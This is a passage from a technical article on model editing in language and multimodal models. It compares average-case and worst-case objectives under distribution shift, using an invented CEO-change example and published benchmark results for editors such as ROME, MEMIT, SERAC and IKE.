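# Worst-case and average-case objectives for robust model editing under distribution shift

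## What a model edit must do, and two ways to score it

Model editing means changing what a trained model answers about one fact or concept while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Retraining it to correct one fact would take far too much computation, so researchers have developed editors, procedures that make a single change with little computation by altering some of the weights or adding a small component to the model. Getting the new answer on one prompt is fairly easy. It is harder to preserve that answer when somebody rewords the question, shows the model another image, or later fine-tunes or compresses the model. Researchers can score an edit by its average loss over such changes or by its loss under the worst of them, and the two scores can differ greatly.

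An invented edit makes this concrete. A firm called Orvane has replaced its head, and the edit is "the chief executive of the firm Orvane is now Lena Marsh". Before the edit, the model completes "The chief executive of Orvane is" with her predecessor's name. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\theta$ for the full list of the model's parameters. The model gives each answer a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target answer:

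$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If the model assigns "Lena Marsh" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this loss, as do most of the editors described below.

### Scope, and the three metrics

An input is in scope if the edit should change its answer, and out of scope if the answer should stay the same. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) defines the scope as the set of inputs whose true label the edit affects. "Who runs Orvane?" is in scope, and "Which sport did Michael Jordan play?" is clearly out of scope. "Who chairs the board of Orvane?" is also out of scope, but it looks in scope because it shares most of its words with the edit prompt. The paper calls such inputs hard out-of-scope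 examples.

The boundary of an edit's scope is less clear than the definition suggests. For example, it is unclear whether the edit should cover "Which firm does Lena Marsh run?" or a question about the town where Orvane's chief executive was born. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, thought it should, and tested edits with an alias in place of the subject, with the question reversed, and with questions one step of reasoning away. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the editor ROME (described below) scored 94.90% on the usual rephrasings from the question-answering dataset ZsRE, but 37.42% with aliases, 46.42% with reversed questions and 50.91% on questions one step away. A score for "equivalent inputs" therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it includes.

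Three metrics have become standard. Reliability is success on the edit prompt itself, generality is success on equivalent inputs, and locality is the preservation of out-of-scope answers. Yao and colleagues write all three as expectations. For generality, with $x_e$ the edit prompt, $y_e$ the target answer, $\theta_e$ the parameters after the edit and $N(x_e)$ the set of equivalent prompts, the formula is

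$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim N(x_e)}\;\mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_y\, p_{\theta_e}(y\mid x)=y_e\Big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the model's most probable answer is "Lena Marsh" and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages it over prompts drawn uniformly from $N(x_e)$. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) also defines generality as an expectation, and *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) still scores it with the uniform average. For models that take images as well as text, *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2023) keeps the same scheme but splits locality into a text part and an image part.

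People say they want something stricter than this from an edit. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines generality as the edited model giving the new answer on every equivalent input, which is a worst-case property. But the generalisation rate it reports is a plain mean over edits and over the equivalents of each edit, so a model can score 95% while failing the property for a large share of its edits.

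The test sets make the property hard to check anyway. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) evaluates ROME on 10,000 ZsRE records, each containing one statement, one paraphrase of it and one unrelated statement. That is enough to estimate a mean across edits, but not nearly enough to determine whether a particular edit holds over its whole neighbourhood, either on average or in the worst case.

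(Locality has a small wrinkle of its own. Yao and colleagues ask that out-of-scope answers stay unchanged, whereas the formal property in Huang and colleagues asks that they be correct. If the model had Orvane's founding year wrong before the edit and has it wrong in the same way afterwards, the edit passes one test and fails the other. Locality here means unchanged.)

### The editors

*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides editing methods into those that adjust the model's parameters and those that add something new to the model.

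The simplest way to adjust parameters is fine-tuning, which means running ordinary gradient training on the new fact until the loss is low. It overfits easily. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the CounterFact dataset, changing only the part of the network that ROME edits, reliability was 99.90% and generality was 97.53%, but locality was only 1.02%, meaning that nearly every unrelated answer had changed.

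ROME treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table, in which a vector $k_*$ for the subject (Orvane) retrieves a vector $v_*$ that carries the fact. It computes, in closed form, a rank-one change to the matrix (one column times one row) that makes $k_*$ retrieve exactly the new $v_*$. MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022) extends this to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME imposes the new fact as an equality constraint, while MEMIT relaxes the constraint to least squares. Both choose the vector for the new fact by minimising the loss averaged over copies of the prompt with random text in front, so both already use a modest form of the average objective.

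Mitchell and colleagues' MEND is a learned model editor. It trains small auxiliary networks on a set of example edits, and these networks then turn the raw fine-tuning gradient for a new fact into a better-targeted weight update.

Other editors leave the original weights unchanged. T-Patcher (Huang and colleagues) adds one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake, or for each wrong token in generated text, and trains it to fire only on that mistake. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies part of one layer into a side memory, edits the copy, and sends a query through the copy only when a routing score passes a threshold. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduces UniKE, which edits models that take both images and text. UniKE adds entries to a feed-forward layer and shifts the attention layer's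 output with examples from an external memory. For all of these editors, $\theta_e$ is the full parameter list of the edited system, including the added parts.

### What can change after the edit

An editor works from one or a few prompts, but users then send others. This is a form of distribution shift, where the inputs or the model itself differ from those used to make and check the edit.

The most obvious change to the input is rewording, but other changes are harder for an edited model to handle. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) review earlier findings that edited models struggle with long or noisy contexts and can revert to the old answer when the user expresses doubt. Somebody who asks about Orvane, reads "Lena Marsh" and replies "Are you sure?" may well get the predecessor's name. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds negated and fact-checking queries to the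 evaluation, on the grounds that an editor can hit its target through shortcuts much like those of an adversarial attack, without the model learning what the new fact means.

For images, Su and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. Their example is an edit that teaches a model about mirror reflections from a picture of a tabby cat looking at itself. An orange cat or a dog in front of a mirror is a semantic shift, and the edit should still apply. A question about how many animals are in a picture with no mirror is a factual shift, and the edit should not change the answer.

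The weights can change too. Developers fine-tune an edited model for another purpose, quantise it (store each weight with fewer digits), or make more edits. The damage from further edits is well documented. Wang and colleagues tested ROME on LLaMA-2-7B and found that reliability, scored over all the edits so far, was 0.85 after one edit, 0.64 after ten, 0.23 after a hundred and 0.01 after a thousand. Reliability for their own method, WISE, fell from 0.98 to 0.77 over the same range. These figures probably should not be used to estimate the effect of fine-tuning or quantisation, since a thousand ROME edits repeatedly change a single matrix, while quantisation changes every weight a little. They do show that an edit that worked when it was made can later be lost, even if nobody edits that fact again.

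### Average risk and worst-case risk

To score an edit under change one first has to state which changes count. That stated set is the perturbation family, $D$, and $d$ is one member of it. Take inputs first. Here $d$ turns the edit prompt $x_e$ into another prompt $d(x_e)$, and $y_d$ is the right answer to that prompt, usually "Lena Marsh" but "yes" if the prompt is "Does Lena Marsh run Orvane?". With $P$ a probability distribution over $D$, the two objectives are

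$$\min_{\theta_e}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta_e;\,d(x_e),\,y_d)\big]
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\min_{\theta_e}\;\max_{d\in D}\;\ell(\theta_e;\,d(x_e),\,y_d).$$

The left-hand objective minimizes the average risk, which is the expected loss when a change is drawn at random from $P$. The right-hand objective minimizes the worst-case risk, which is the largest loss that any member of the family produces. Both minimize over the edited parameters that the editor can reach.

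For changes to the weights the prompt stays put and the parameters move. Now $D$ is a set of vectors with as many entries as $\theta_e$, for instance all vectors shorter than some radius, and $d$ is added to the edited parameters:

$$\min_{\theta_e}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta_e+d;\,x_e,\,y_e)\big]
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\min_{\theta_e}\;\max_{d\in D}\;\ell(\theta_e+d;\,x_e,\,y_e).$$

Quantisation fits this form if $d$ is the rounding error, and later fine-tuning fits it if $d$ is the total change in the weights. In both cases the actual $d$ depends on $\theta_e$, so a fixed $D$ is an approximation that must be large enough to contain $d$.

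None of these formulas accounts for locality. If $D$ holds only rewordings, a model that answers "Lena Marsh" to every question solves the input version perfectly. Editors therefore add a penalty or a constraint for out-of-scope inputs, which can also use an average or a maximum. Scialanga and colleagues mix the two in their formal statement, which minimizes the expected loss over in-scope inputs while requiring the output to stay the same on every input outside the scope. They call this a "robust optimization problem", which could be confusing because much of the literature uses that phrase for the maximum, and their in-scope part is an average.

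For any $P$ on $D$, the average risk is at most the worst-case risk, so a low worst-case risk guarantees a low average risk, but not the reverse. The average risk depends on $P$, and a prompt that almost nobody sends hardly affects it. The worst-case risk ignores $P$, so it can depend heavily on which prompts $D$ includes. If $D$ includes one garbled prompt that no reader could connect with Orvane, the worst-case risk may simply be the loss on that prompt. Much of the work in a worst-case method is deciding which prompts belong in $D$. *Beyond Binary Edits Robust Multimodal Knowledge Editing with Adversarial Subspace Alignment* (2026), for example, perturbs the model's internal representation of the input in the directions hardest for the current parameters, and then needs a separate check that the meaning has not drifted too far. Strictly proving that the meaning is unchanged is "non-trivial",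 according to the paper.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Authors use the phrase for at least three different quantities. Write $\ell_d$ for the loss of the edited model under the change $d$.

The worst single input is the maximum above, $\max_{d\in D}\ell_d$. One bad prompt is enough to make it large.

To compute the worst group's mean, we first divide the prompts into named groups, such as short questions, long conversations and expressions of doubt. The worst group's mean is then $\max_g \mathbb{E}_{d\sim P_g}[\ell_d]$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of prompts within group $g$. If the Orvane edit fails on 4 of 200 long conversations, that group still has 98% accuracy, so the four failures barely affect this criterion.

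The mean loss under the worst distribution in a set is $\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}[\ell_d]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of distributions over $D$. Minimising it is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Both of the other quantities are special cases. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution on $D$, the maximum is the loss on the single worst prompt. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the mixtures of the named groups, the maximum is the largest group mean, because the mean loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group means and cannot exceed the largest of them. This second case is group DRO. Su and colleagues pose multimodal editing as a DRO problem in which they minimise the largest mean risk over a set of "environments", each with its own distribution of images, texts and answers. An editor that solved their problem exactly could still fail on individual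 prompts in every environment if those prompts were rare in each.

Adversarial training, the best-known worst-case method in machine learning, adds a further complication. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write its objective, the adversarial risk, for a classifier $h$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

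where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations $\delta$ of an input $x$ with label $y$, and the supremum is, for practical purposes, a maximum. (Here $\ell$ compares a prediction with a label.) The supremum is on the inside. It finds the worst perturbation around each example, and the expectation then averages those worst losses over examples. Their experiments are on image classifiers, but the structure carries over directly to a batch of $n$ edits with prompts $x_i$ and a common family $D$:

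$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{d\in D}\;\ell(\theta_e;\,d(x_i),\,y_{i,d}),$$

with $y_{i,d}$ the right answer to the changed prompt $d(x_i)$. Suppose the batch has 1,000 edits, that 999 of them have a worst loss of 0.05, and that the Orvane edit has a worst loss of 6, meaning that some rewording leaves "Lena Marsh" with a probability of about a quarter of one percent. The adversarial risk of the batch is then about 0.056, which looks excellent. Whoever needs every edit to hold has to take the maximum over $i$ as well.

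## How a good average can hide a failed edit

Take the Orvane edit on its own and suppose that two editors have each made it. Editor A leaves the model with a loss of 0.05 on 98% of phrasings and a loss of 4.0 on the other 2%, perhaps the questions that mention Lena Marsh's predecessor. Editor B leaves it with a loss of 0.20 on every phrasing. A's average risk is

$$0.98\times 0.05+0.02\times 4.0=0.129,$$

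which is lower than B's 0.20, so the average prefers A. The worst-case risk is 4.0 for A and 0.20 for B, so the maximum prefers B.

Mean loss favors A, which looks odd when we convert the losses back into probabilities. B gives "Lena Marsh" a probability of 0.82 on every phrasing. A gives her 0.95 on most phrasings but about 0.02 on one in fifty, where the model will almost certainly name somebody else. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, raising the probability from 0.82 to 0.95 gains nothing, because it answers "Lena Marsh" either way. Yet that increase lowers the mean loss enough to outweigh A's failures on the bad phrasings.

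Counting successes instead of averaging losses would put B ahead, by 100% to 98%. That helps, though somebody comparing two rows of a results table could easily take a two-point gap for a tie. (Quantile loss and CVaR can prefer either editor, depending on the share of cases they look at.)

### What a low mean guarantees

A low mean does rule some things out. The loss is never negative, so if a share $s$ of phrasings each have a loss of at least $t$, those phrasings alone contribute at least $s\,t$ to the mean. The share therefore cannot exceed the mean divided by $t$, which is Markov's inequality:

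$$\Pr_{d\sim P}\big[\ell_d\ge t\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}[\ell_d]}{t}.$$

A natural threshold is $t=0.693$, the logarithm of 2, because at that loss the new answer has a probability of one half. Below that loss, no other answer can be more probable. For editor A the bound is $0.129/0.693=0.186$, so the mean guarantees that the edit holds on at least 81.4% of phrasings. Nothing stronger follows from the mean alone, because a model with a loss of 0.693 on 18.6% of phrasings and zero on the rest would have the same mean. The same calculation for B allows failures on up to 28.9% of phrasings, although B has none. The mean loss would have to be below 0.007 to guarantee that an edit fails on no more than 1% of phrasings.

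There is a similar bound on the worst phrasing. With $N$ equally weighted phrasings, the largest loss is at most the sum of all the losses, and the sum is $N$ times the mean:

$$\max_{d}\ell_d\;\le\;N\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\ell_d.$$

How useful this bound is depends on $N$. A mean of 0.129 over ten phrasings caps the worst loss at 1.29, which leaves "Lena Marsh" with a probability of at least 0.27. Over a hundred phrasings the cap is 12.9, which only guarantees a probability of about two in a million and is too weak to be useful. An editor trains on only a handful of prompts, so a low mean over them also keeps the maximum low. If the mean is 0.05 on six prompts, for example, none of the six can have a loss above 0.30. But users draw from a large family of changes, over which a low mean no longer ensures a low maximum.

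### Averages over phrasings, edits and metrics

A and B differ on a single edit. Published scores also average over many edits, which can hide failures in another way that doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

Suppose an evaluation tests 1,000 edits with 10 phrasings each and reports 95% success, which means 500 of the 10,000 trials failed. If the failures are concentrated in as few edits as possible, 50 edits fail on all ten phrasings and the other 950 never fail, so 95% of edits hold on every phrasing. If the failures are spread as widely as possible, 500 edits fail on one phrasing each, so only 50% of edits hold on every phrasing, even though the average is still 95%. If failures occurred independently, about 60% of edits would hold on all ten phrasings, since $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$.

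These cases call for different repairs. Fifty edits that fail on every phrasing are easy to find and redo, because almost any test prompt will expose them. Five hundred edits that each fail on one phrasing are harder to find, because each passes nine checks out of ten. An evaluator can tell the cases apart by also reporting the share of edits that succeed on every phrasing tested, which can be calculated from the existing trial results.

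Averaging over metrics can also hide a failed edit. The fine-tuned GPT-J that Yao and colleagues tested had a locality of only 1.02%, meaning that it changed nearly every unrelated answer. Yet the plain mean of its reliability, generality and locality is 66.2%, which looks like the score of a mediocre editor. The harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest term, is 3.0%. But each metric is already an average over phrasings and edits, and taking the harmonic mean of the metrics doesn't reveal failures hidden by those averages.

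### The weights of the test mix

Editor A had the better average because bad phrasings made up only 2% of the mix. If their share is $q$, A's mean is $0.05+3.95q$, which exceeds B's 0.20 once $q$ is above about 3.8%. If the evaluator had written four bad phrasings into every hundred instead of two, B would have had the better average, with no change to either editor.

Weights also determine what the mean can guarantee about a particular phrasing. For any phrasing $d$ with probability $P(d)$ in the mix,

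$$\ell_d\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d'\sim P}[\ell_{d'}]}{P(d)},$$

so the guarantee weakens as the phrasing gets rarer, and for a phrasing that the test set leaves out there is no guarantee at all. In practice the weights usually come from how many prompts of each kind somebody happened to collect. They seldom reflect how often users ask such questions, or how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When the average itself falls

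An edited model can do badly under distribution shift without any average having concealed it. The early work on image models is mostly of this sort. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, edited image classifiers and then corrupted the test images with blur, noise, weather effects and the like. They defined two penalties. Let $f$ be the model before the edit and $f'$ the model after it, let $D_{\text{orig}}$ be test images for the original task and $D_{\text{edit}}$ test images for the edit, and let a tilde mark a corrupted version:

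$$\text{original-task penalty}=\mathrm{Acc}(f',\tilde D_{\text{orig}})-\mathrm{Acc}(f,\tilde D_{\text{orig}}),$$

$$\text{editing-task penalty}=\mathrm{Acc}(f',\tilde D_{\text{edit}})-\mathrm{Acc}(f',D_{\text{edit}}).$$

One of the edits teaches a classifier to recognise vehicles on snow. When the corruption is blur, the original-task penalty uses blurry pictures from every class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many of which show dogs. The editing-task penalty uses blurry pictures of vehicles on snow.

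A broader test combined 17 concepts with 8 visual styles (giving mountains the texture of autumn trees, for example) to make 136 editing datasets, then applied 19 types of corruption at 5 severities to each dataset's test images. Both penalties were negative for every editing method. The original-task penalty is more informative because it compares two models on the same images, which isolates the damage from the edit. The editing-task penalty compares one model on clean and corrupted images. Almost any classifier does worse on corrupted images, so a negative value is weak evidence that the edit is especially fragile.

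Rewriting, the method from which ROME descends, makes a low-rank change to one layer. It kept more of the original model's robustness than fine-tuning the same layer did, at every corruption strength. The researchers acknowledge that their implementation of rewriting centres the features differently from the published one, and that there was a small leak between training and test data. On average, the editing sets reused 0.2% of the images whose corrupted versions appear in the robustness test.

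They also tried to limit the damage by interpolating weights. With $W$ the original weights and $W'$ the edited ones, they used

$$(1-\alpha)W+\alpha W',\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and chose $\alpha$ to trade accuracy on the edit against accuracy on everything else. Their own variant fine-tunes a single layer before interpolating. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with three tasks on which CLIP is weak: handwritten digits, house numbers, and estimating distances from a car. On the distance task, some single layers kept more accuracy on corrupted ImageNet than whole-model fine-tuning did at every measured value of $\alpha$. On the two digit tasks that advantage appeared only close to the fully edited weights, and some layers did worse than whole-model fine-tuning. The evaluator still picks $\alpha$ by looking at two averages, so the method offers no protection to a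 rare input that fails at every acceptable setting.

Brown and colleagues show that editing lowers performance on the original task on average across datasets, edited layers and corruption types. They did not analyse individual ImageNet classes, so an even loss across all classes and the collapse of a few would look alike in their plots. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for language models. Across 13 models with between 1 and 123 billion parameters, AlphaEdit, a later relative of MEMIT, improved accuracy within the edited domain but reduced stability on out-of-distribution and adversarial questions.

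### Failures under ordinary conversation

There is better evidence from language models that a good score can hide a failed edit, because researchers have retested high-scoring edits with different prompts. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on Llama-2-7B with CounterFact, using sixteen prompt forms. Three had no added context: the direct prompt, the benchmark's own rephrasing, and a fill-in-the-blank version. Twelve put a direct, fill-in-the-blank or pronoun version after a long context, either an encyclopedia passage about the subject or a simulated dialogue, with or without irrelevant material mixed in. In the last form, the user doubted the answer. A test counted as a success if the new answer appeared anywhere in the generated text, a lenient standard.

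Ma and colleagues also tested SERAC and IKE. SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a query falls within the scope of any of them. IKE changes no weights and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples of how to use it. The table gives success rates in percent for four editors on the most relevant forms, along with the mean and minimum over all sixteen forms. The means and minimums are calculated from the scores that Ma and colleagues report.

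| Editor | Direct prompt | Benchmark rephrasing | Fill in the blank | User doubts the answer | Mean of 16 forms | Lowest of 16 forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 99.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 1.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 24.2 | 59.4 | 24.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 74.7 | 66.7 | 16.9 | 44.3 | 16.9 |
| SERAC | 100.0 | 97.9 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 29.1 | 0.4 |

SERAC is the clearest example of a high score hiding a failed edit. It does nearly perfectly on the benchmark's prompts but fails on almost every fill-in-the-blank question, because its classifier classifies questions in that format as unrelated to the edit and sends them to the unedited model.

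Two real systems, IKE and MEMIT, show the same disagreement as editors A and B. IKE leads by 25 points on the mean of the sixteen forms, but MEMIT leads on the worst form, 24.2% to 1.3%. Neither is much use to someone talking to a sceptical customer. The doubting prompts are harsh, since one of the two contains an explicit objection and suggests the old answer, but a user who remembers Orvane's previous chief executive would say much the same thing. On the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, MEMIT did better under doubt, at 58.7%, although it did worse on the direct prompt.

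Ma and colleagues also tested edits in whole conversations. They took 50 counterfactual edits that MEMIT had made successfully and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each edited fact through related topics without giving away the new answer. Human annotators found that the model went back to the old answer in 38% of the dialogues and retracted the new answer without settling on either in another 22%. These percentages count edits rather than prompts, and all 50 edits had been scored as successes, so the results show directly that edits can pass the test and still not last a conversation. The annotators also found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the dialogues, but these are harder to attribute to editing because a model of this size can hallucinate without being edited.

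The same study found that the benchmarks favor obscure subjects. Subjects in CounterFact and ZsRE mostly have encyclopedia pages with hundreds to a thousand monthly views, while subjects in ordinary question-answering datasets are often around a hundred times more popular. Popular facts were harder to edit robustly. For the most viewed subjects, success on rephrased prompts was about 14 points below average for ROME and about 11 points below average for MEMIT, while success on direct prompts fell only slightly. An average over mostly obscure facts therefore gives little weight to the edits that users are most likely to test.

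In 16% of CounterFact records and 43% of ZsRE records, the unedited model already assigned the new answer at least as high a probability as the old one. Many evaluations count an edit as successful if the new answer ends up more probable than the old, so these records raise the mean while testing very little.

### Negated questions

An editor can fail every question of a certain kind without lowering its score if the test mix contains none of them. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* applies this to negation. MEMIT and similar methods find the point in the network where a small change most strongly steers the output towards the new answer, which is usually at the last word of the subject. The edit may therefore tie the subject's name to the new answer and ignore the words in between, including any negation.

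To check, the researchers tested nine editors of this type on two models (Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and four datasets, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They asked each edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", which is the standard test, and then the same sentence ending in "is not". They also repeated the editing with negated statements, for example that her mother tongue is not English, and used both prompts again.

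After MEMIT edited Llama-3 on Multi-CounterFact, the model produced the target on 98.2% of ordinary queries and on 69.4% of negated ones, where the target is the wrong answer. Across all nine editors, the rate for negated queries ranged from 52% to 89% on three of the four datasets. On Wiki-CounterFact, it was between 4% and 8%, while success on ordinary queries was between 65% and 78%. The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets therefore overstates its results.

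Another weakness of the negated queries is that an unedited model might already complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English" some of the time, since that was true before the edit. The results tables give no rate for the unedited models, so it is hard to say how much of the 69.4% comes from the edit.

Editing with a negated statement and then prompting with the ordinary sentence gives firmer evidence. After MEMIT edited Llama-3 with negated claims, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, the model still completed the ordinary sentence with the target ("English" in this example) on 81.5% of Multi-CounterFact records. There is no reason to expect this of an unedited model that has learned the old fact. Even on Wiki-CounterFact the figure was between 34% and 56%, depending on the editor. The word "not" seems to have little effect on what these editors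 write into a model, even where the edited model can respond to the word in a question.

The edited models also scored much lower on a fact-checking test than on the ordinary prompts. The researchers turned each edit into a statement and asked the model whether it was true, leaving out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit. For MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3 passed 64.6% of these checks, compared with 98.2% on the ordinary prompts, and Qwen2.5 passed 37.3%, compared with 93.4%. Leaving out those statements lowers the scores by removing some easy passes, but probably not by enough to explain gaps this large.

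An average hid these failures, and adding a few negated queries to the benchmark would not expose them. If such queries made up 2% of the test mix, MEMIT's score of 98.2% on Llama-3 would fall only to about 96.8%.

### Overfitting to the subject

Negated queries had no weight in the standard score. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the prompts that reveal a failed edit are included but outnumbered. The paper's benchmark, EVOKE, contains 1,489 edits and asks questions that share something with the edit but have a different answer. Relation-specificity prompts keep the relation and change the subject, like asking who runs some other firm. Subject-specificity prompts keep the subject and change the relation, like asking when Orvane was founded. For both, the score is the share of prompts on which the model assigns a higher probability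 to the correct answer than to the edit target.

ROME on GPT-J does well on three types of prompt but fails on subject-specificity prompts. The new answer beats the old one on 99.90% of edit prompts and 99.27% of paraphrases. On relation-specificity prompts, the edited model scores 79.64%, not far below the unedited model's 84.28%. On subject-specificity prompts, it scores only 6.77%, compared with 80.35% for the unedited model. When asked for another fact about the edited subject, the edited model gives the edit target an average probability of 54%. In the invented case, it would tend to answer "Lena Marsh" when asked what year Orvane was founded.

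EVOKE has 458 subject-specificity prompts and 10,310 relation-specificity prompts. If all the prompts were pooled, ROME would score 76.5%, against 84.1% for the unedited model, which looks like a small loss. If the two tasks were weighted equally, the scores would be 43.2% and 82.3%. ROME's failure on subject specificity is visible only because Zhang and colleagues report the tasks separately. Plain fine-tuning does worse on relation specificity, scoring 9.74% there and 61.5% on subject specificity. Its pooled score would be about 12%, so its failure would be obvious. Pooling would therefore favor ROME over fine-tuning because of the prompt counts, regardless of which mistake is worse.

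The subject-specificity failure is less extreme on Llama-2-7B, where ROME scores 45.63%, compared with 97.38% for the unedited model. Because these scores are averages over edits, they show what kind of question fails but not which edits succeed.

Training on a wider range of prompts can improve the average over in-scope prompts while making the model worse on inputs that the average leaves out. When Zhang and colleagues replaced MEMIT's usual five random-prefix copies of the edit statement with paraphrases, the paraphrase score improved and every other score got worse. They suspect that the model had learned to output the target whenever the subject and relation appeared, regardless of wording. Adding five other facts about the same subject instead improved the scores on all the tasks prone to overfitting, so whether a wider range helps depends on the kind of prompts used.

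One proposed remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), trains the edited model to process the new fact much as the unedited model does when the prompt contains it. On GPT-J, LTI raised MEMIT's subject-specificity score from 17.69% to 29.91% but lowered its paraphrase score from 95.23% to 91.03%. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* included MEMIT with LTI among the nine editors it tested. On Llama-3 and Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT with LTI gave the edit target on 66.9% of negated queries, only slightly better than the 69.4% for MEMIT alone.

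## Setting up and solving the worst-case problem over inputs

When Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained MEMIT on paraphrases, its paraphrase score rose and its other scores fell, so the choice of training prompts matters. It matters even more under a worst-case objective, which requires specifying the perturbation family before training. There are four common ways to do this.

### Choosing the family

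The simplest family is a finite list of phrasings. For the Orvane edit, somebody might write twenty prompts, including direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and an expression of doubt. Twenty forward passes then give the worst-case loss exactly. A person can read every prompt, check that it still asks who runs Orvane, and write down the right answer where it isn't "Lena Marsh". But the list misses whatever its writer didn't think of. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, a list with only the direct prompt and the benchmark's rephrasing would have given SERAC a worst case of 97.9%, although SERAC failed nearly every fill-in-the-blank question.

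Named groups cover more kinds of shift. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) treats the training data as a mixture of groups and allows the test distribution to be any other mixture of them. For an edit, this covers any change in how often users send each kind of prompt, such as a sudden rise in doubtful follow-ups. This doesn't cover kinds of prompt that have no group, or failures that are rare within a group. Whoever collects the prompts has to check that they keep their meaning, and someone has to label each training prompt with its group, though the model doesn't need the label in use. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups by asking which shortcuts a model might learn. In one of their tasks, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "never" usually accompany a contradiction, so they grouped examples by label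 and by whether such words appeared. An editor's known shortcuts, such as ignoring "not", could define groups in the same way.

A norm ball, by contrast, is defined around embeddings, the vectors into which a language model first turns the tokens of a prompt (words or parts of words). The ball contains every small change $\delta$ to those vectors with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a ball of this kind for images, where each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". With text, the ball provides infinitely many points without anyone having to write them, and a gradient can guide the search through them. But almost none of the points correspond to actual text, so nobody can read them to check the meaning. The ball also misses ordinary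 rewording. "Who runs Orvane?" and "The chief executive of Orvane is" have different numbers of tokens, so no small change to the vectors turns one into the other.

Finally, the family can be a set of distributions close to a reference distribution $P$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_d Q(d)\log\frac{Q(d)}{P(d)},$$

which is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ moves weight to prompts that $P$ makes rare. Suppose $P$ gives ten phrasings a weight of 10% each. A KL ball of radius 0.1 lets the weight on one of them rise to about 26%, while a radius of $\log 10\approx 2.3$ allows all the weight to go to a single phrasing, which brings back the plain maximum. As Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) point out in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the divergence is finite only if $Q$ stays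 within the support of $P$. A KL ball around a sample therefore contains no new prompts. It covers changes in how often users send the sampled prompts, and its members keep their meaning exactly as well as the sample does.

(A Wasserstein ball, which measures how far probability has to move, can reach prompts outside the sample, but it needs a sensible distance between prompts. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate it by adding a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.)

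Choosing the size of the set is a problem for all four. Michel and colleagues note that the set must be large enough to contain the test distributions of interest, but that if it is too large, it may contain distributions on which no model can do well. The second problem can be stated precisely for model edits.

### When the family reaches outside the scope

A list of prompts can include a separate correct answer for each prompt, but training on an embedding ball normally uses the same target, "Lena Marsh", at every point. This assumes that every point in the ball represents the same question.

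Suppose the assumption fails, and the ball around "The chief executive of Orvane is" includes a prompt $x'$ that asks who chairs the board. The chair is Piet Halloran. Generality over the ball requires "Lena Marsh" at $x'$, and locality requires "Piet Halloran". The two probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at least one of them is a half or less, and

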